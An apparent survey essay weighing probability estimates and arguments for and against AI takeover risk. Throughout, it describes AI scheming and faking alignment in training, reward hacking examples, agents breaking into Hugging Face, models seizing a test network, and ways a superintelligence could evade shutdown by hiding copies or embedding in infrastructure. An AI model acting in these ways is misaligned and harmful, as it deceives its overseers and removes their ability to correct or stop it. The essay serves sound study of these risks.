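The table has a 50% row because the review lists the chance of a shutdown as 60% but later describes it as roughly a coin flip. The difference between the two figures makes little difference to the total. The blogger made a real concession in January 2026, on learning that a powerful AI could probably run on a personal computer, but that had little effect either. Raising the chance that the AI could win from 70% to 80% increased the total only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

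Alignment matters far more, because the calculation includes two chances for it to succeed, which together divide the risk by about eleven. A reader who agreed with everything else but thought alignment was certain to fail both times would put the risk at nearly 29%. That is still well short of near-certainty, mainly because of the shutdown step.

Like Carlsmith's, these probabilities are conditional, so each should take into account the failure of the earlier safeguards. The later ones probably do not. The reasons given for expecting deliberate alignment to succeed include shaping the AI's drives by reinforcement learning and training it in many different environments. These methods closely resemble the ordinary training that has already failed by this point. If that failure raised the chance that deliberate alignment would also fail from 30% to 60%, the total would double to 5.2%.

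The shutdown figure has a similar weakness. An AI that had defeated two attempts at alignment might have done so by concealing its aims, in which case there might be no near-miss to alert anyone. Lowering the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 40% as well would bring the total to 7.8%. On the other hand, the failures might have been so obvious that governments were already alarmed, which would make a shutdown more likely. Overall, the connections between steps seem more likely to raise the estimate than to lower it. The calculation is a good argument against near-certainty but a much weaker one for a figure as low as 2.6%.

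The blogger also admits that they may be overconfident, and notes that several people they respect give much higher figures, including Carl Shulman, a researcher who puts the risk at 20%. The blogger questions whether they can be ten-to-one confident that Shulman is being unreasonable. If they gave Shulman's figure a one-in-ten chance of being right and kept their own otherwise, their estimate would rise to 4.3%. Uncertainty tends to push low estimates up, because they have little room to fall. For example, someone with an estimate of 1% who came to see a 2% chance that the right figure was 30%, and an 8% chance that it was zero, would end up at 1.5%.

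Deferring to others can also lower an estimate. In 2026, another blogger multiplied the probabilities of a different set of steps and got 42%, then gave 60% of the weight to superforecasters, generalists with accurate records on short-range questions. The superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, so the blogger's final figure was 17%. The blogger's figure a year earlier was 3.4%, and most of the rise came from changing how much to discount the calculation, not from new evidence about AI. A middling estimate may therefore reflect a view about whom to trust as much as a view about each premise.

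### Why the two camps want different policies

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race to superintelligence, and think most other measures are hopeless otherwise. MacAskill prefers "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that would each reduce the risk a little, including ways to slow AI down at the critical time. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another review of the book, similarly argues that slightly different stories of takeover lead to quite different plans for research and policy.

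MacAskill fears the book's message could do harm. People might neglect easier improvements, or concentrate AI development so tightly that a few humans could seize power. They might also give up, believing that disaster is certain without a ban and that a ban will never happen. He describes talking to someone who was rich enough to double charitable spending on AI safety and who took the risk of takeover very seriously. This person assumed "AI safety" meant stopping AI, thought that was a dumb idea, and was annoyed to hear about it.

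Bensinger replies that a much lower estimate would still justify stopping, because nobody would let their family board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. MacAskill agrees that the present situation is crazy and that the option to slow down would be extremely valuable. The blogger compares a risk of about 3% to putting the whole world in a car driven by a ten-year-old. Both camps think companies are taking an unacceptable gamble with other people's lives.

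The size of the risk does not settle which policy is best. Suppose that a campaign for a ban has a 5% chance of success and that a ban would remove the risk entirely. Someone who puts the risk at 95% would expect the campaign to reduce it by 4.75 percentage points, and someone who puts it at 10% would expect a reduction of half a point, but both reductions are a twentieth of the risk. If the pessimist thinks technical work and ordinary regulation could remove only a hundredth of the risk, while the optimist thinks they could remove a third, the pessimist will prefer the campaign and the optimist will prefer the alternatives. They would make the same choices even if they agreed on the size of the risk.

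Christiano expects his centre's work over the next few years to lower the risk of takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, and considers this an exceptional opportunity. His estimate allows for the chance of failure, as he thinks the centre has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goal, which is to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour well enough to predict when they will misbehave. He would welcome more time, but thinks delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very hard even after dramatic evidence of danger, and is less likely than not.

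MacAskill notes that someone could, without contradiction, put the risk at 10% and believe that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he knows nobody who holds both views. In practice, the people who expect other measures to work are the same people who expect humanity to survive.

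## The view that powerful AI will probably not be misaligned

Some critics agree that AI will soon surpass people at almost everything and could even defeat them, but see little danger because they doubt it would want to. For example, the blog post *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, expresses "no doubt" that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether we should think of AI as having preferences at all.

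Critics give three main reasons for expecting powerful AI not to have dangerous aims: it may have no stable aims, it may have aims close to what its developers intended, or it may have other aims that would not lead it to seize power. If every powerful system fits at least one of these descriptions, the argument for catastrophe fails, so a critic can be unsure about each of them and still think the risk is small. MIRI disagrees on all three points, holding that superintelligence is very likely to have goals, that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that building it with the wrong goals would be lethal.

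### Whether AI will have aims at all

In January 2025 the mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, recorded a conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. His main argument was that an AI could not want to kill us all unless it had wants, which he doubted. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now counts this among the "layer-1 arguments", which occur to people when they first think about a subject and have well-known answers. By then he had read Yudkowsky and Soares's book and learned more about the break-in at Hugging Face. He has gone from dismissing the risk to not knowing how large it is. He says he is "far too uncertain" to urge any particular view, but he has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety.

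Others have not changed their minds. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry answers "nothing much". The usual reply is that an AI can be dangerous without having desires like ours. A chess program wants nothing in the ordinary sense, but it will take your queen if that helps it win, and the best way to predict its moves is to treat it as trying to win.

A better version of the objection is about behaviour. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that "goal-directed" covers a wide range of systems. At one extreme is a utility maximiser, which always takes the action whose outcome scores best on a fixed measure, and so has reason to control anything that affects its score. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could settle for red cubes, but they would still compete for the energy needed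 to make them.

A thermostat is at the other extreme. A cleverer one might open the windows as well as adjust the heating, and a much cleverer one might keep your room at 68 degrees by paying for research and building a mining empire. Grace argues that AI could be useful without going nearly that far. For example, a robot might tidy a house by following a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway, without looking for strange new ways to do the job.

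Grace also doubts that companies would want a maximiser. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximisers tend to do terrible things when their goals are slightly misspecified, they will also do many smaller things that annoy their owners.

Some theorists expect AI systems to become more like maximisers without being designed to, because inconsistent preferences put a system at a disadvantage and a clever system would have reason to correct them. Grace replies that a system whose preferences run in a circle might fix one inconsistency and leave the circle intact. Nobody has measured how strong the pressure towards maximising is, or how goal-directed a system must be before it becomes dangerous.

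Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, questioned whether AI systems plan. In a comment on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he compared a version of the Go program AlphaGo that simulates how the game might continue after each move before choosing one with a version that plays whatever move its neural network suggests. The second version might play well, but more time would not improve its decision, whereas a person or a program that plans can find a better move by thinking longer. Another reviewer replied that a large enough network would eventually learn to run such simulations internally. Garfinkel thought this conceivable, but only for a network with very many layers.

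This doubt is now largely out of date. Today's leading models write out their reasoning before they act, and they usually do better when they can reason for longer, which is how Garfinkel identifies a planner. In 2022, Grace described a possible future in which customers mostly wanted systems like the early GPT models, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. That scenario is also largely out of date, because companies now sell agents that work on a task for hours, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face found routes that nobody had given them.

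But an agent can plan and carry out a task without having goals beyond it. Grace imagines AI systems that make strategic plans for Walmart and behave like someone trying to make it profitable, but never consider manipulating everyone's brains to raise its profits. Nothing that happened in 2026 rules out such systems. The claim that AI has no aims is now hard to defend, but AI's aims may still be too local and inconsistent to be dangerous.

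### Whether training produces the aims developers intend

The case for alignment by default is that a system trained to be helpful will turn out more or less helpful. Pessimists object that many different aims would produce the same good behaviour in training. Carlsmith set out a version of this objection for scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while waiting for a chance to pursue its own. A schemer could have almost any aim and still earn high rewards by pretending, whereas an AI that is not a schemer needs fairly specific aims to earn them. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so, other things equal, training is more likely to produce a schemer.

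Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers of up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of these problems. The number of possible functions that get all 992 right, and give any answers whatever to the rest, is

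19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561

Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. If training had picked one at random, the network would almost certainly not have learned to add, but it did.

They argue that it is a mistake to treat all the possibilities as equally likely merely because we don't know which will happen. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle in which an equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, and we have to find the chance that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle. The chance is one third if you choose the two ends at random, a half if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and a quarter if you choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has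 no definite meaning until someone specifies how the chord is chosen. The claim that most possible goals are deadly has the same problem, since training does not draw goals from a list.

The best reply to Belrose and Pope, from a commenter on their essay, is that we can count possibilities without giving them equal weight. Training favours simple rules, and the rule for addition is far simpler than a list of arbitrary answers, so a count that gives simple rules more weight correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. But helpfulness may have no such advantage over other aims. An AI that understood its situation and wanted something different could work out that it should give the right answers during training. More examples will eventually expose a network that has learned the wrong rule for addition, but they won't expose an AI that schemes well enough to get every example right.

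This is a real gap in the comparison with addition. But the reply assumes an AI that already plans ahead, knows it is in training and cares about what happens afterwards. The commenter also concedes that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a deceiver must keep track of both the truth and the story, and this counts at least slightly against schemers. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a position between the two, arguing that counting gives some evidence, but less the further it is from how developers actually train AI. For example, clever animals usually have legs because evolution selected for them, even though very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs. We don't know how hard it would be to select as reliably for AI that doesn't kill us.

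Belrose and Pope also deny that an AI has a true inner goal that its developers could get wrong. On their view, "goal" is a label for a pattern of behaviour. Nothing inside a frog determines whether it is snapping at flies or at small black dots, and evolution only had to produce a frog that got fed. Similarly, developers only have to produce an AI that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet. But the difference between the two descriptions matters when the frog's surroundings change, because it may also snap at a small black pellet. A superintelligence's surroundings would change too.

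Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1% or less. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty with 0.1% would cut his total from 5.1% to about 0.013%. This substitution goes further than Belrose and Pope do, since an AI can be misaligned without scheming. The total also depends heavily on how confident one is in their argument. Someone who was 90% sure of the 0.1% figure, and otherwise accepted Carlsmith's 40%, would put the premise at about 4.1% and the total at 0.5%, roughly forty times higher.

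Even if training doesn't produce exactly the intended aims, it may come close enough. People's values differ, and Grace argues that an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse for you than a future run by other people. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. An AI whose values left out boredom, for example, might judge the best possible future to be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but an AI that has learned from many photographs hardly ever does. She adds that none of this holds if training accidentally produces a schemer, whose values could be almost anything.

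Today's models understand human values better than the early literature expected. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours so that it could test more drugs. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, put the idea to GPT-4o, now an old model, which refused, saying that its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering. This is good evidence against the old picture in which programmers write down a goal and a machine follows it to the letter. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because a model hiding its real goals would give the same answer.

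Developers can sometimes correct an AI's wrong aim with a small change to its training. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the AI learned to go right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed this. Optimists can fairly point out how small the change was, but pessimists can answer that the researchers knew exactly what had gone wrong.

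### Whether most aims would lead an AI to seize power

An AI with the wrong aims might still leave people in charge. Those who expect otherwise usually cite what Bostrom called the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as surviving and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal.

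Thorstad thinks this conflates claims of very different strength. Power may be useful to an AI that doesn't pursue it, and an AI may pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, strictly speaking. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control, or want something else so much that it would accept their losing control to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without obliterating every rival, since it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

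Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests the thesis with decision theory. It considers a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random. These desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out, and Sia chooses the act with the highest expected value, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other, because reversing the sign of every number turns a preference for one act into an equally strong preference for the other. For a single choice between two acts, random desires therefore give no reason to expect Sia to choose the one that brings more power.

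Gallow does find three biases when the choices are more complicated. Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, acts that keep her desires as they are, and acts that give her more choices later. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, new technology or becoming cleverer. The three biases may also be slight, since choosing one of four options 26% of the time would count as a bias towards it. Gallow concludes that these biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building superintelligence.

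The critics disagree about how much of the thesis survives. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. By contrast, an influential 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues aims to show that most possible rewards favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown, since an AI that has been switched off has few options. But keeping options open is far short of conquering the world, and Turner has since written, in a memo that mainly criticises counting arguments, that the alignment field is "partially founded on fundamentally confused ideas".

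The best answer to these critics is that developers don't choose aims at random. If Sia only wanted to deliver a pint of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would waste time. But companies want AI that can run businesses and cure diseases, and money, computers and freedom from interruption are useful for such long and ambitious projects. Developers are also trying, with uncertain success, to give AI the same reasons that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank.

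Carlsmith's premise is only that some AI systems will seek power, not that most will. If companies trained 50 powerful models, and each independently had a 1% chance of dangerous aims, the chance that at least one had them would be 39%. The chances would not actually be independent, because companies copy each other's methods. That makes it less likely that at least one model has dangerous aims, but more likely that many do.

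Grace's last argument is that an AI needs long-term goals to have much reason to take over the world. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game should not spend the time raising money to improve their chess. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies have little reason to build AI that does. Short-term goals make a takeover less likely, but an AI concerned only with its present task could still have a motive for one if it could act quickly. The route to takeover that Christiano described in 2026 requires only that a model be motivated to avoid a penalty.

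### What small misbehaviour shows about larger aims

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an analogy with evolution instead of a theory that data could refute. There is now a good deal of data on AI misbehaviour, but most of it concerns minor cases.

Thorstad gives several examples. Researchers rewarded one AI for leaving as few visibly unwatered tomatoes as possible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another was supposed to stack a red toy brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on how high the top of the red brick was, so it stood the red brick on end and let it fall. A third, trained to open chests with keys, began to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

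None of these aims would threaten humanity. Thorstad argues that no known case of an AI carrying the wrong goal into new surroundings comes close to supporting the argument for catastrophe, and that many of the cases involve very simple systems. He expects such errors to become rarer as AI becomes more capable and trains in a wider range of situations. Pessimists can point to the break-in at Hugging Face as a sign that much more capable agents still misbehave. Optimists can reply that cheating at a task is very different from wanting to rule the world.

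Bayes' rule shows how both sides can look at the same test score and draw different conclusions. Start with Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty, and imagine that a new model almost never cheats in safety tests. Suppose that such a good score has a 90% chance of appearing if alignment is not so hard and a 60% chance if it is:

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

The score would lower the probability of the premise from 40% to 31%, and Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to about 4%. A pessimist might think a misaligned model is just as likely as an aligned one to get this score, because it could detect a test and behave well. That pessimist should not change their estimate. Even if a model never cheated in 1,000 runs, its true rate of cheating could be as high as 0.3%, and the tests might not include the rare situation in which it would do something much worse.

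Someone might also think that today's models pose little risk because they are too weak to take over. That would be a reason to lower Carlsmith's 40% estimate for disempowerment, at least while AI stays that weak, but not to change his 40% estimate for alignment difficulty.

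## The view that AI will not gain enough power to take over

Someone can accept that companies will build powerful AI and that some of it will be misaligned, but still expect people to stay in charge. A hostile system might be too weak to win, it might need help that people could refuse, or people might notice and stop it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for catastrophe to two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Scientific barriers could make the first premise false. The second could be false even if some systems had murderous aims, as long as people could reliably detect and disable them.

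### The superforecasters' answer to Carlsmith

In 2022 and 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probability of each of his premises. They worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform and revised their answers. Their final medians date from May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (2023) | Superforecasters compared with Carlsmith |
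|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 1.2 times higher |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 times higher |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 1.5 times higher |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 2.6 times lower |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 times lower |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 times lower |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the whole first half of the argument. Their first three figures multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. But their last three multiply to only 0.5%, about 49 times lower than his 25%:

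(0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58) × (0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40) ≈ 0.42 × 0.005 ≈ 0.002

Their medians therefore imply an overall probability of 0.2%, although they stated 1%. Such a gap can arise without anyone making a mistake. For example, three forecasters might judge two premises, with the first giving 10% and 90%, the second 90% and 10%, and the third 10% to both. The median for each premise is 10%, and these multiply to 1%, but the forecasters' own overall probabilities are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

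The last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is partly a question of values. Two people could agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about how bad it would be for AI systems to run the world, for example because one of them thinks people could live well without power. Carlsmith was less inclined to defer to the superforecasters' estimate of 40% for this premise because he thought it was more a philosophical question than a forecasting one. If any permanent loss of human control counts as an existential catastrophe, the product of the medians rises from 0.2% to 0.5%.

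The largest disagreement about events is over disempowerment. Combining Carlsmith's figures for disempowerment and catastrophe with the superforecasters' figures for everything else gives a total of 4.0%, not far below his 5.1%. A superforecaster who kept the median estimates for the last three premises but became certain of the first three would reach only 0.5%, so persuading them that alignment is hard would raise their estimate very little.

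Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. Their answers also varied with the question. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than ten times the product of their medians, though over a period 130 years longer.

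### Whether capabilities will level off

The simplest reason to expect AI to stay too weak to take over is that it will stop improving. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that making neural networks bigger would not make them reliable. He did not rule out machines matching people, but expected that they would need to combine neural networks with older methods that follow explicit rules.

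AI has improved greatly since then. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* for November 11, 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous high and ahead of the earlier trend. The same month, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. A computer checked every step of the proof. Marcus could fairly point out that a proof checker is the kind of rule-following program he wanted to combine with neural networks. That would help explain why progress has continued, but it gives no reason to expect progress to stop.

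A better case for a plateau is that tests overstate progress, because they mostly cover tasks with answers that are easy to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tests and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers about AI, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. OpenAI reports more progress on smaller pieces of research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that its agents had completed 46% of their assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Kapoor and his co-authors still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

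David Thorstad, who also doubts that most AI systems would seek power, disputes a narrower claim in his 2024 paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it far exceeds human ability. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. For example, doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

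A simple model, made up for illustration, shows why this matters. Say that the first improvement takes 12 months, that each improvement makes research *r* times faster, and that each new improvement is *d* times harder to find than the last. The time needed for the *n*th improvement is then

12 × (*d*/*r*)^(*n* − 1) months

If each improvement doubles the speed of research while the next problem is only 1.5 times as hard, the improvements take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and any number of them will be finished within four years. Some physical limit would stop this, but AI might be far more capable than humans by then. If each problem is three times as hard as the last, the improvements take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though AI is doing the research. Thorstad is right that self-improvement alone does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. But the history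 of chips does not show which case applies to AI, because the number of human researchers grew slowly, while a company could run millions of copies of an AI researcher.

Others object to the idea's origins. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debates to 1990s science fiction, especially Vernor Vinge's, and call it a scandal that this dream still shapes them. These origins may explain why some people find the idea so attractive, but fiction can anticipate real inventions, and we can measure how much AI speeds up research.

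Opinion has also moved among people who expect slower progress. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a discussion between Ege Erdil, who thinks AI will most likely take until about 2040 to automate all work, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil estimated a chance of around 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo estimated more than 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that either probability justified a serious plan.

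A plateau in AI capabilities would protect humanity only if it came before AI could take over, and nobody knows how capable AI would have to be to do that. Carlsmith's timelines premise does not require a singularity, so someone who thinks AI will level off somewhat above human ability has already granted that premise.

### Whether intelligence brings power

The argument made by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, does not depend on AI reaching a plateau. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over a long period through the actions of people and institutions, rather than to act as a new species that might outwit us. The central claim is also the title of Narayanan's October 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence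 Isn't Power*.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new technology takes time to change the world. Companies have to turn a model into a useful product, users have to learn how to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt, and each of these stages can only go so fast. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the last century, though the harm from the delay is well known. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

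Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI cannot remove these obstacles by improving its own design, because they lie outside it. They told readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 that this was no reason to agree with their argument, just as a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to disagree.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy overnight, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could take over. A hospital has to approve a diagnostic tool before its doctors can use it, but a hacker can break into the hospital's systems without approval. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face even though the company had never adopted them. An AI that seized power by hacking, theft or fraud could bypass many of the slow procedures on which Narayanan and Kapoor rely, although it would still need factories, electricity and people to keep them running.

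Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this difference. They offer largely separate arguments about the economy and about safety, and say that a reader may accept one and reject the other. Their safety argument is that people can control AI without aligning it, and that "it doesn't even seem particularly hard". A bank does not need to know whether a clerk is honest if the clerk can't move money without a second signature. Similarly, a company can limit an AI's access to other systems, record what it does and require approval for dangerous actions. These measures would limit the harm from misaligned AI.

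Narayanan and Kapoor also think people's abilities are much less fixed than the usual comparison with superintelligence assumes. Modern forecasters are far better than our distant ancestors because they have polling, statistics and computers, and they will improve further by using AI. A hostile AI would therefore have to defeat people equipped with the best available tools, including other AI systems. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason to expect evolution to have made humans as good as possible at such things. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the problem itself sets the limit, not human biology. If nobody can predict an election much better than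 a good team with good polls, greater intelligence would help little.

Their prediction about persuasion now looks doubtful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not clearly against anyone's interests, so this does not refute the prediction. Covert manipulation, which a takeover might require, also seems harder than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against people's views on an economic policy whenever the policy came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation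 moved it by 21.

Hacking provides more direct evidence about power, because a system that can break into computers can gain access that nobody chose to give it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports tests of two OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The range imitated a well-protected company, and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. Both models took over the network without help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. But the models ran without their usual safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than the institute had intended.

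This result should make us less confident that hostile AI would be too weak to do serious damage, which matters for estimates of both high-impact failures and disempowerment. It is weaker evidence about whether such a system could keep power once people tried to remove it. If the superforecasters doubled their 5% for disempowerment because of such results, the product of their medians would also double, but only to 0.4%.

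Narayanan and Kapoor now take the possibility of self-improving AI more seriously than they did in their original argument. In 2025 they said their thesis held even if AI improved itself, but conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as an example. He still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation that will, among other things, look for early signs of self-improvement.

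Kapoor and Narayanan have also put more emphasis on safety. In September they published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), a response of more than 13,000 words to the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents, in which they seek a middle ground between cybersecurity experts and people who work on AI safety. By November they were calling for a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one. They want the central aim to be resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. The incidents suggest that control requires more care than their 2025 remark implied, but do not show that it is impossible, since OpenAI had clearly not applied the strictest controls available.

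Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability of catastrophe, and a 2024 essay of theirs argues that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. They say that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale", so a reader who finds them persuasive but is not certain might put the probability of disempowerment at 1% if they are right and at Carlsmith's 40% if they are wrong. A reader who was 80% sure that they were right would average these to 8.8%, and Carlsmith's total would fall from 5.1% to 1.1%. For a reader who was 50% sure, it would fall only to 2.6%. In both cases, most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that their whole view is mistaken.

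### Whether people would catch the danger in time

Even if AI could overpower us, people might have many chances to stop it first. Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He assumed they would then turn the computers off. By 2023 he considered AI an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

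Richards, Lajoie, Sridhar and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so it would have as much reason to keep us alive as we have to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. In their view, it could do without us only if machines ran the entire economy, and people could reconsider at many points before that happened. It could use weapons to kill large numbers of people only if it had access to them, and governments could refuse to build such weapons or to connect them to AI.

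Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this view the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. According to this argument, people can prevent a catastrophe because a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints, including the decisions to build it and to give it resources or weapons, and people could intervene at any of them.

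Swoboda and colleagues think the argument falls short, partly because most of the checkpoints would come too late. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. It might also become so embedded in power grids and communications that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption.

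This is a strong objection if AI becomes a superintelligence before anyone intervenes. But it assumes that superior intelligence would overcome almost any obstacle, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. It also has little bearing on systems that are only slightly more capable than people, or much better at hacking but not at running a power station. Switching off such a system might be quite feasible.

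An AI's dependence on people gives less protection than Richards and colleagues suggest. Farmers control the cattle they depend on. An AI that needed human workers would have reason to keep them alive, but it could still take control of the world and build robots to replace them later. So their argument is stronger against sudden extinction than against disempowerment.

Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but doubt that people would use it. People would first have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and new abilities have often surprised developers, who still understand little about how their models work. Companies and countries would then have to agree to stop, although each might profit by continuing. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined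 it. The politics have since changed, and in 2026 Dario Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier". Companies may not act on such calls, but this one is some evidence that they might cooperate.

To lower an estimate of risk, the argument also has to show that the checkpoints make people likely to act, not just able to. People often fail to prevent disasters even when they are able to, as with floods and fires for which they had plenty of warning.

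Having many checkpoints at which people could stop a dangerous AI seems to make a takeover unlikely, but less so if all the checkpoints could fail for the same reason. If there were five, and people had an independent 70% chance of stopping the AI at each, it would get past all of them only 0.24% of the time. But people might miss every checkpoint because they didn't realise that the AI was dangerous, or because they were so afraid of a rival country that they pressed on regardless. If there were a 10% chance of such a shared failure, the overall chance of missing every checkpoint would be about 10.2%, and adding more checkpoints would hardly reduce it.

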